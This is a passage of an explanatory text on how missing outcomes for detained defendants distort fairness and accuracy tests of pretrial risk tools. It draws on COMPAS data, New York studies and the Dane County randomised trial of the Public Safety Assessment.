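Now suppose that the judges did not choose at random. In group A they spotted danger, and the 50 people they detained would have had a misconduct rate of 60%. In group B, detention mostly depended on who could pay bail, and the 150 detained people would have had a rate of 30%. The true false positive rates become

group A: (90 + 20) / (90 + 20 + 720) = 13.3%

group B: (30 + 105) / (30 + 105 + 720) = 15.8%

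| False positive rate (invented groups) | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants only | 11.1% | 4.0% |
| Same-score imputation | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Everyone's would-be outcomes | 13.3% | 15.8% |

The tool wrongly flags group B more often. The released defendants suggest the opposite, and imputation shows no gap at all.

Even if judges were equally perceptive about both groups, imputation could still hide a difference in false positive rates. If 60% of the detained people in each group would have committed misconduct if released, the true false positive rates would be 13.3% in group A and 11.1% in group B, but imputation would still give 14.3% for both. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the error in the imputed gap between two groups' overall misconduct rates equals the difference between the groups' imputation errors.

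If released, 60% of group A's detained defendants and 30% of group B's would commit misconduct, so the imputed rates are 20 points too low for group A and 10 points too high for group B. Judges detain 5% of group A and 15% of group B, so imputation understates group A's overall misconduct rate by 1 percentage point and overstates group B's by 1.5 points. The true overall rates are 17.0% and 14.5%, but imputation gives 16% for both. The errors cancel in a comparison between the groups only if they are equal, so when judges detain one group three times as often, the error in its imputed rate must be one-third as large and in the same direction.

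If the detained people's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the false positive rate would be between 13.3% and 15.3% in group A and between 11.1% and 17.2% in group B, a range about three times as wide. Because these ranges overlap, the records couldn't show which group the tool wrongly flags more often.

### Who is in the Broward County data

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published the best-known fairness test of a risk tool, an analysis of COMPAS, the commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida. According to its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a low score.

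Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied with a different measure, the share of defendants with a medium or high score who were not rearrested. That share was 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so by this measure the tool erred slightly more often against white defendants.

ProPublica obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used the scores to decide on release before trial, so the journalists kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. Their error rates cover 7,214 of them. Follow-up began on the day of scoring, which was usually within a day of the person's arrival in jail, and ended by April 1, 2016. The journalists did not count time in jail or prison toward the two years of follow-up.

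Under these rules, the data can include outcomes for detained people, which the New York studies lack. A Broward defendant held until the case ended could still enter the data after leaving jail, with two years of freedom in which to be rearrested. The people missing are mainly those who stayed locked up too long to have two years of freedom. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, list the absence of people who remained incarcerated as a limitation of the dataset.

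The Broward data therefore have fewer missing outcomes, but those outcomes do not measure pretrial misconduct. Pretrial misconduct can happen only while the case is open, whereas a two-year window can also include a sentence, probation and months without supervision. If a judge detains a man with a low score for six months and police arrest him again a year and a half after his acquittal, his score counts as an error even if he would have behaved perfectly while awaiting trial. ProPublica also left out arrests for missing court, so a woman who skipped every hearing counts as a success if police did not arrest her for anything else.

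Substituting the later outcome for the missing one also assumes that jail doesn't change how people behave afterwards. Coston and colleagues state this assumption and cite an audit of COMPAS that reached equivalent conclusions without it.

### What the Broward findings can bear

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the two-year file also wrongly includes 998 people scored after April 1, 2014, who could not have had two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped the late-scored people who were not rearrested and kept the ones who were. Removing these 998 people lowers the rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

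| Broward County | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Rearrested people with a low score | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Flagged people who were rearrested | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

Correcting the mistake can't change the false positive rates, because they involve only people who were not rearrested and the mistake added only people who were. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction has a larger effect on Northpointe's measure, the share of people with a medium or high score who were not rearrested. After the correction, that share is about half, and the gap between the groups widens from 4 to 6 points.

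The people who stayed locked up are harder to dismiss, because, as in the invented groups, losing flagged people who would have behaved makes a false positive rate too low. A rough calculation shows how many it would take to close the gap. There would have to be about 580 missing white defendants with medium or high scores who would not have been rearrested, and no such missing Black defendants:

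(349 + 580) / (1,488 + 580) = 44.9%

ProPublica's two-year file omits 3,115 people who had no new offence and appear in a fuller version of the data. Most were probably scored too late to be followed for two years. If late scoring was at least as common among people with no new offence as among people who were rearrested, time in custody could explain the omission of no more than about 1,100. To close the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, more than half of these would have to be white defendants who were flagged, a group that made up 12% of the people in the error-rate tables. If Black defendants were held longer than white defendants, the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

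The finding holds for rearrest over two years, though rearrest partly reflects where police patrol. It doesn't show how often COMPAS wrongly flagged people who would have stayed out of trouble and come to court while awaiting trial, which is what a judge at a first hearing needs to know.

### Measuring an algorithm's disparity in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, studied discrimination in an algorithm's pretrial release recommendations. They defined discrimination as they had in their study of New York's bail judges, as the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would have the same outcome if released. The algorithm was trained on data from released defendants, did not use race, ethnicity or gender, and recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share that the city's judges released.

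For each racial group, let t be the share of defendants whom the algorithm would release, μ the share who would commit misconduct if released, and ρ the share who are in both categories. Then

release rate among people who would commit misconduct = ρ / μ

release rate among people who would not = (t − ρ) / (1 − μ)

The algorithm gives everyone a recommendation, so t is known. The four unknowns are μ and ρ for each group. Arnold and colleagues estimated them as in the earlier study, by extrapolating across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

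The estimates of μ are the same as before, 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. The estimates of ρ are 22.6% and 21.3%, respectively. A rough calculation converts these estimates into release rates.

| Share the algorithm would release, New York (rough calculation) | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Defendants who would not | 85% | 83% |

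Averaged over all defendants, the disparity is about 8 points, or three-quarters of the algorithm's overall racial gap of 10.4 points. Almost all of it is among people who would commit misconduct, where the algorithm would release white defendants much more often than Black defendants. Comparing false positive rates alone, the measure that made COMPAS notorious, would have shown a gap of only two or three points.

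The researchers then repeated the test on released defendants only, as most evaluators would, and the disparity was only 1.2 points lower. Selective labels had little effect here, probably because New York's judges released white and Black defendants at rates only 7 points apart, compared with 50 points in the invented high bands. The distortion could be larger in another court, but an evaluator can easily check how far release rates differ between groups at each score.

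### Fairness adjustments that inherit the judges' choices

Once a test finds a gap, a developer may adjust the tool until the gap closes. In the first version of the invented groups, where the tool was already fair, the released-only rates were 11.1% for group A and 4.0% for group B. To equalise them, the developer could flag only 36% of group A's high band, chosen by lot, and continue to flag all of group B's. Among released defendants, both false positive rates would then be 4.0%. Among all defendants, they would be

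group A: 0.36 × 120 / 840 = 5.1%

group B: 120 / 840 = 14.3%

The developer has turned a fair tool into one that wrongly flags group B almost three times as often, yet the tool now passes the official fairness test. The judges were also more inclined to jail high-band defendants from group B. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove more generally that when a prejudiced earlier policy determined which outcomes are on record, a new policy adjusted to be fair on those records will still reflect the same prejudices.

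### Removing the disparity from the inputs

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, adjust the tool using estimates for all defendants instead of only the released ones. They study formulas that add up points, like the Public Safety Assessment. In such a formula, the racial gap in average scores among people with the same would-be outcome is a sum over the inputs:

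score gap = sum of (gap in the input × weight on the input)

Suppose that, among defendants who would have the same outcome if released, 35% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants have an earlier felony conviction, perhaps because police and prosecutors treated them differently in the past. If the formula adds 10 points of predicted risk for a conviction, this input raises Black defendants' scores by 1 point on average relative to white defendants' scores. The remedy is to subtract the difference in conviction rates from each Black defendant's value for that input, do the same for every other input, and refit the formula. No input then differs on average between Black and white defendants who would have the same outcome, so no set of weights can produce a gap in their average scores.

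The calculation requires the average would-be outcome and how it varies with race and with each input. The researchers again estimated these by extrapolating across judges, using 567,687 New York cases, 265 judges and 12 inputs, such as age, earlier convictions and type of charge. A conventional formula, fitted to released defendants, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same would-be outcome. The researchers also found a gap when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing than rearrests do.

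Correcting for the missing outcomes alone cut the formula's mean squared error by about 12.5% but left the racial gap at 2.7 points. Adjusting the inputs as well removed the gap and kept the error 12.1% below that of the conventional formula. In New York, the racial gap therefore came largely from the inputs rather than the missing outcomes.

The corrected formula was bound to look more accurate, because the error was calculated from the same extrapolated quantities used to fit it. The size of the gain also depends on the extrapolation. The conventional formula was a weak baseline, with an error of 0.24, about the same as predicting the average misconduct rate for everybody. The racial gap after correcting for missing outcomes is also uncertain, ranging from 2.1 to 4.2 points depending on the extrapolation curve.

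The adjusted formula may also count as unlawful disparate treatment because it explicitly uses race, while the conventional formula may be open to a claim of disparate impact. Arnold and colleagues say the legal standing of their algorithms is unclear.

### Looking for a fairer tool that is just as accurate

In a legal challenge, the question is often whether the court or lender could have used an equally accurate but less unequal tool. Coston and colleagues answer it by searching all models of a given type whose accuracy is close to the existing tool's. For COMPAS, they considered models based only on age and number of earlier offences, and kept those whose prediction error was within 1% of COMPAS's.

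| Black–white gap in average predicted risk, Broward County | Smallest among similar models | Largest among similar models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −6.0 points | 12.0 points | 19.4 points |
| Rearrested defendants | 4.9 points | 12.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Defendants not rearrested | 4.4 points | 11.7 points | 17.4 points |

COMPAS had a larger racial gap than any of these models, so accuracy can't justify all of it. But every model still had a gap among people with the same outcome. The Broward data limit the comparison, in part because they leave out people who remained in custody.

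Coston and colleagues studied how missing outcomes affect such a search using 7,414 loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 44.9% of which the bank had funded. They simulated decisions and defaults so that they knew every outcome. For every method, testing only on funded applicants understated the gap between applicants from poorer and richer areas. Filling in the missing defaults worked better, but the simulated decisions depended only on recorded facts, so the assumption behind imputation held by design.

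*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines what a regulator can establish without that assumption. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, while being better on at least one of these measures. This is hard to determine because the missing outcomes affect the errors of both the algorithm and every alternative.

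The paper makes the assumption most favorable to the existing algorithm, that it was right about every case with a missing outcome. If an alternative still does better, that same alternative lowers the error in both groups without making fairness worse, whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose the tool flags a band of 200 people, judges released 180 of them, and 72 of those released committed misconduct. Flagging everyone in the band is wrong about at least 108 people. Flagging nobody is wrong about at most 92, which would happen if all 20 detained people would have committed misconduct. If judges had released only 50 people, of whom 20 committed misconduct, either choice could have fewer errors.

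This result covers only one measure of fairness, whether the tool flags an equal share of each group. That measure doesn't depend on outcomes, so missing outcomes affect only accuracy. The result also treats a needless detention and a missed offence as equally bad, which few judges would accept. The October 2026 draft extends the exact frontier to other measures if outcomes are missing at random, but does not yet apply the method to real cases.

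### When each decision changes the next round of data

A court that keeps using a tool also changes the records on which it will later test that tool. Valdrighi and colleagues study decision rules that learn from such records over repeated rounds. They show that a rule with no disparity among the people it accepts can still be unfair to the population. One common test measures the share of people who would have behaved if released that the rule did release. This test is useless when a court looks only at released people, because the share is then 100% for every group.

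One new method imputes the missing outcomes and limits the possible error by accepting some people whose imputed outcomes are uncertain. In a simulated loan market, it ended with a 3-point gap between two groups in the chance that an applicant who would repay a loan received one. Fairness methods that used data only on accepted applicants ended with gaps of 30 to 41 points.

A simulation built on COMPAS data is less persuasive. The gap between racial groups in the share of correct decisions was 5 percentage points with the new method and 6 to 13 with the fairness methods that had outcomes only for released people. A comparison method that had every outcome still had a gap of 8 percentage points, so missing outcomes don't explain all of the difference. The simulation also penalised new offences so heavily that release raised the expected score only for people with more than a 90% chance of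 not reoffending. One method ended every run with exactly its starting score of 1,000 points, the same score it would have had if it had jailed everyone.

In both simulations, recorded facts fully determined each person's chance of a good outcome, so judges could not have had other information that helped predict it. The method also works only if the decision-maker has accepted at least some people of every kind it now rejects. A court would therefore have to release some defendants it would rather detain.

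## Testing a tool that judges already use

Once a court has adopted a risk tool, it has to check whether the tool works on its own defendants. The usual check omits detained defendants, and the tool now influences who is detained. But the court can run an experiment by randomly choosing which judges' hearings come with a score.

### What validation studies leave out

National guidelines recommend that each jurisdiction run a validation study, which tests its tool against local outcomes, about every five years. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe such studies as checks on whether a tool's risk bands match the misbehaviour rates of released arrestees. On that description, the studies leave out people who stay in jail.

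In *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025) list every exclusion from their initial 20,326 cases from June 2018 to December 2021.

| Pennington County | Cases |
|---|---|
| Still open | 8,320 |
| Charges dismissed or dropped | 1,742 |
| Guilty plea at first appearance | 1,020 |
| Bail set | 2,956 |
| Held without bail | 118 |
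| Released on probation | 32 |
| Release terms missing from the record | 1,568 |
| Released on a promise to return, and tested | 4,570 |

The study dropped the bail cases because the records did not show who had paid, and the cases held without bail because those defendants had no opportunity for misconduct. These 3,074 cases are 40% of the 7,644 total when combined with the tested cases. Of the tested defendants, 37.1% were rearrested before their case ended. For all 7,644, the worst-case range for that rate is 22% to 62%.

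Zottola and colleagues acknowledge the limit by recommending another study with a broader sample, but their ratings still come from the 4,570. They rate an AUC below 0.55 as poor, 0.55 to 0.63 as fair, 0.64 to 0.70 as good and anything higher as excellent. On that scale, the tool was poor at predicting missed court dates and fair at predicting new arrests. In most of the dozen earlier validations they list, each of the tool's scores rated good or better. In the invented court, the AUC among released defendants is 0.66, which is good, but its worst-case range of 0.47 to 0.81 runs from poor to excellent.

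Excluding open cases probably also removes some of the clearest failures, because a defendant who skipped court and never came back has an open case. The county's system lets staff record a missed court date or a new arrest, but not both. People arrested before they could miss a hearing therefore count as having appeared, which may be one reason the failure-to-appear score did so badly. According to the report's summary, about two-thirds of released people had neither outcome. But if nobody can have both, the report's own counts (1,700 missed court and 1,697 were rearrested) leave only about a quarter with neither.

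A broader rule keeps everyone who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this rule in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. It adds people who paid bail, but gives someone who was free for a day the same weight as someone who was free for a year.

### When judges follow the score

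Zottola and colleagues were surprised by how many released defendants had high scores. The average score for new arrests was 3.8 out of 6. This helped the validation, because high scores can be tested only if some defendants who receive them are released.

Suppose the judges in the invented court start following the tool and cut release in the high band from 40% to 10%. They now release 20 of the band's 200 people instead of 80. If 8 of the 20 commit misconduct, the recorded rate is still 40%, but the true rate for the band could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. The worst-case range widens from 60 points to 90.

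The court also becomes slower to notice change. Suppose it introduces text-message reminders, and the true misconduct rate in the high band falls from 40% to 25%. With 80 people released, an evaluator would expect about 20 cases of misconduct, with a margin of error of about 9 points, and could rule out the old 40%. With 20 released, the evaluator would expect 5 cases, with a margin of about 19 points, and could not rule it out. Those 20 may also be unrepresentative of the high band, because judges may make exceptions only for the most reassuring defendants. A low misconduct rate could then mean that the tool overstates risk or that the judges chose well.

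The tool's underestimates of risk are therefore easier to detect than its overestimates. When it gives low scores to risky people, judges release them and the misconduct appears in the records, but when it gives high scores to safe people, judges jail them and the records don't show the mistake.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* uses a small example to prove how far this can go. In a version with 1,000 loan applicants, 900 are of one type and 100 of another, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single setting, and raising it favours the smaller type at the expense of the larger. A lender with everyone's outcomes would set it to zero and accept them all. A lender that starts above zero accepts only the 100, sees them all repay, and raises the setting to its maximum on retraining. The lender never learns that the other 900 would have repaid. No applicant has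 changed behaviour, so the error comes entirely from the missing outcomes.

The paper assumes a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar people, so the outcomes of accepted applicants narrow the possible range for similar rejected applicants. In a simulated loan market, this reduced the average range for rejected applicants to about 8 points and kept the model close to one trained on every outcome. A doubly robust method failed in the same simulation, perhaps because a strict cut-off gives rejected people no chance of acceptance. But the limit cannot be learned from accepted applicants when a strict cut-off decides who is accepted. When the researchers estimated it from data, they used a small group accepted at random.

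### Releasing people in order to learn

A court could do the same by releasing some defendants it would normally detain. Suppose the invented court releases 30 of the 120 detained people in the high band, chosen at random. If 18 commit misconduct, the court can estimate the rate for all 120 at 60%, give or take about 15 points, without assuming anything about what judges saw in the courtroom. The estimate for the whole band is then 52%, give or take about 9 points, which excludes the 40% from same-score imputation.

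Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out when it is worth releasing people to learn how likely they are to behave. In Wei's model, a release has a reward of 1 − c if it goes well and −c if it goes badly, and a detention has a reward of 0. If c is 0.8, release is worthwhile only for people with more than an 80% chance of behaving. The decision-maker doesn't know this chance and can learn it only by releasing people.

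For example, a court might think that defendants of a certain kind have either a 95% or a 55% chance of behaving, and that the two are equally likely. The average is 75%, so each release loses 0.05 units on average, and a court that ignored what it could learn from releases would detain them all. Releasing 20 of them loses 1 unit on average but will almost certainly show which rate is right. If it is 95%, each later release gains 0.15 units, or 30 units over the next 200 such defendants. Since there is an even chance of that, the trial's expected later gain is 15 units, against an expected loss of 1.

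Wei proves that if later results count for less than immediate ones, the best policy is lenient at first and grows stricter as evidence accumulates. It may eventually stop releasing people of a given kind for good, after which no new outcomes can correct a mistake. If results in the distant future count as much as present ones, the best policy always leaves some chance of release. Wei also describes earlier work by Kilbertus and colleagues, who showed that a strict cut-off can keep later policies worse than they need to be, and that a policy with some randomness makes it possible to learn the best one.

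The model assumes that everyone is identical and has a fixed chance of behaving well. Court reminders, supervision and laws change, so a court that stopped for good would take a larger risk than the lender or judge in the model.

### Objections to release by lot

The British lender that accepted almost everyone bore the losses from its own experiment. If a court released 30 people at random and 18 committed misconduct, victims, witnesses and court staff would bear the consequences without having had a say in the experiment. Much of the misconduct would probably be missed hearings. But if the 30 behaved like the riskiest 1% of defendants in New York, police would rearrest about two of them for a violent crime, and a judge would have to explain to the victims that the court had released their attackers at random.

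There is also a legal difficulty, because a bail judge is supposed to decide about the person in the courtroom. In Illinois, a judge must find that no conditions of release would be enough before detaining someone, and could hardly then release that person to get better data. If the court released some of the 120, the other 90 could reasonably ask why they had to be detained.

Random release also puts defendants at some risk. Most would prefer to go home, but a released person who misses a hearing may face a warrant, and consent means little when the alternative is jail. Randomly detaining people would be far worse, because it would jail people whom a judge was ready to release, so any lottery should only add releases.

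The best reply to objections to a release lottery is that chance already decides who goes home in many cases, because defendants are assigned almost at random to strict or lenient judges. A planned lottery among defendants on whom judges disagree would make release only slightly more arbitrary. It would also teach us little, because comparisons between judges already cover those defendants. The comparisons miss defendants whom every judge would detain, and the objections to a lottery are strongest for this group. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* leaves the social harm of making worse decisions to gather data as a question for future work.

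### The Dane County trial

Randomising the information that judges receive avoids most of these objections, because a judge still decides every case. In Harvard Law Today's *Transforming law into a science*, Greiner argues that judges and lawyers should rely on randomised trials more than on anecdote, as medicine came to do. He and colleagues at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran such a trial in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

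The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment together with a local formula, the Decision Making Framework, that turns its scores into a recommendation. In a random half of first appearance hearings, the court commissioner, who does the judge's job at that stage, received a printout with the scores and the recommendation. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see it too. In the other half, nobody had the printout. Cases were randomised individually, so the same commissioner decided some cases with the printout and some without.

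The commissioner chose between a signature bond, which is release on a promise, and cash bail. This choice did not always determine who was released, since some people paid their bail and went home, and some with signature bonds stayed in jail because of a hold from another authority. The would-be outcome here is what a defendant would do if given a signature bond.

### Why the unknown number cancels

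Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail in each half of the trial would have behaved without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two halves can be compared without that number.

The argument is easiest to follow with release and detention. Let N be the number of people in a group who would commit no misconduct if released, and let C be the number of those whom the judges did release. The wrongly detained are everyone else who would have behaved:

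wrongly detained = N − C

C is on record and N is not. But a coin flip decided which group each case joined, so N is the same in both groups apart from chance. Using 1 for the group with the score and 0 for the group without it,

(N − C₁) − (N − C₀) = C₀ − C₁

N drops out, and both remaining terms count released people who committed no misconduct. Suppose the invented court runs this trial with 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the score, the judges decide as before, and with it they release 700 people, of whom 95 commit misconduct. The last two rows use the versions of the court with riskier and safer detainees, in which 777 and 837 people, respectively, would commit no misconduct if released.

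| Invented trial | Judges alone | Judges with the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, with misconduct | 119 | 95 | −24 |
| Released, no misconduct | 621 | 605 | −16 |
| Wrongly detained, riskier detainees | 156 | 172 | +16 |
| Wrongly detained, safer detainees | 216 | 232 | +16 |

The score prevents 24 releases that would have ended in misconduct and causes 16 needless detentions, so the judges make 8 fewer mistakes whatever the detained people would have done. But if a needless detention is more than 1.5 times as bad as a release that ends in misconduct, the judges did better without the score.

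The method needs no model of misconduct and no assumption about why judges detain people. It does require that the printout affect defendants' behaviour only through the recorded decision. A commissioner or defence lawyer who told a defendant about the score might break this condition. Supervision is a more serious worry, because the printout also recommended a level of supervision, but Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. If the score led to closer supervision of some people on signature bonds, a signature bond did not mean the same thing in both groups.

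The commissioners might also have learned from the printouts and used what they learned in cases without one, which would make the groups look more alike. To reduce such influence between cases, the researchers kept only first arrests. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to do this. A person enters the trial a second time only after a new arrest, which may depend on what the commissioner decided the first time. The groups are alike at the first arrest, but the people who return may differ between them.

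### What the trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Of these defendants, 18% missed court, 25% were arrested for a new offence and 5% for a violent one.

| Commissioner's decision and the tool's recommendation | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
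| Only the tool favoured cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the commissioner favoured cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All | 943 | 948 |

The printout raised judges' agreement with the tool from 69.9% to 75.5%. It hardly changed the number of signature bonds, which was 705 in each group, but it did change who got them. It did not reduce the share of wrong decisions, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new arrest or a violent arrest.

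This does not rule out a small benefit. If the printout only ever moved commissioners towards its recommendation, it changed about 5.6% of decisions, so the share of wrong decisions could have fallen by at most about 5.6 percentage points. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of two groups of this size has a margin of error of about 7 points. The researchers adjusted for defendants' records, which should narrow the margin, and they call their estimates relatively precise, but an improvement of a point or two would have been hard to detect.

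The final report, by Danser and colleagues, covers the whole trial with two years of follow-up. Among defendants who scored 5 for new arrests, commissioners gave signature bonds to 45% when they had the printout and 58% when they didn't. Bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. Yet 28% of all defendants in the group with the printout were arrested for a new offence, compared with 27% in the other group, and there was no significant difference in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial fairness.

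Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool predicts poorly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. That comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail. If commissioners set unaffordable bail for the riskiest high scorers, the high scorers who got out would be much like other released defendants, and the tool could seem to predict worse than it does.

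Their other explanation is that bail doesn't deter misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail. If that is right, then beyond this trial too, the recorded behaviour of people given low bail would be almost the same as their behaviour on a signature bond, and the missing outcomes would matter much less for that group. But the 5% is an estimate of something nobody observed, and it can't apply to people whose bail keeps them in jail.

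The result fits with *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the evidence on risk assessment in criminal justice, which concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The tool acting alone

The trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, so nobody counted the well-behaved people it would have released. Without that count, N does not cancel out.

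Some of the unknowns still drop out. In the invented court, the judges and the tool both detain the same 120 people in the high band, so whatever those people would have done counts equally for both. The comparison depends on the people they disagree about. The tool would detain 80 whom the judges released, which corrects 32 mistakes and makes 48 new ones. It would also release 140 whom the judges detained. If u of those would commit misconduct, releasing them makes u mistakes and corrects 140 − u. The tool's mistakes minus the judges' mistakes are therefore

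(48 − 32) + u − (140 − u) = 2u − 124

The tool makes 124 fewer mistakes if none of the 140 would commit misconduct, and 156 more if all of them would. It makes fewer mistakes overall if fewer than 62 would.

In Dane County, the same calculation for the group without the printout uses two sets of people. Only the tool favoured cash bail for 195 people, whose outcomes are recorded, and only the commissioner favoured it for another 89, whose outcomes are not. As a rough guide, we can assume that the 195 committed misconduct at the same rates as all defendants in the trial.

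| Extra mistakes among 943 defendants if the tool had decided (rough calculation) | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|
| Counting violent arrests | 86 | 264 |
| Counting missed court dates | 36 | 214 |
| Counting any new arrest | 8 | 186 |

The tool comes out worse in every row, even if all 89 would have behaved. It recommended cash bail for many more people than the commissioner did, and most of them stayed out of trouble on signature bonds. If the tool ranks people at all well, the 195 would have had higher rates than average and the lower limits would fall, the last one possibly below zero.

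The second group also helps narrow the range. When commissioners had the printout, they set bail for fewer people whom the tool would have released (7.4% of all cases instead of 9.4%), so more of the relevant outcomes are on record. Because the groups are alike, the researchers can combine their results, which by a rough calculation cuts the width of the range from about 19 points to 15 or less.

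In their full analysis, which allows for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the tool alone would impose significantly more needless bail than the commissioner. Its overall share of wrong decisions is also significantly higher when the outcome is a violent arrest. For that outcome, they prefer the commissioner as long as needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a violent arrest. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. Someone who thinks a violent crime is ten times as bad as needless bail gives needless bail a weight of 0.1, which is below the first threshold, so the trial doesn't show which is better by that person's standard. The tool was not clearly preferable at any weight they tried.

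Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges in another city did worse than an algorithm, which seems to contradict this result, but they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the commissioners set it in about 25%. The strictness of the local formula therefore counts against the tool in the trial, and a formula with a higher cut-off might have done better with the same scores.

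The same records can test any rule that gives a decision for each defendant. The researchers gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024 that is far weaker than current ones, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Like the tool, Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioners and would have imposed more needless bail.

Dane County can't repeat the comparison with newer defendants because staff were to print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody from January 3, 2020, leaving no group without it (county memo, Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).
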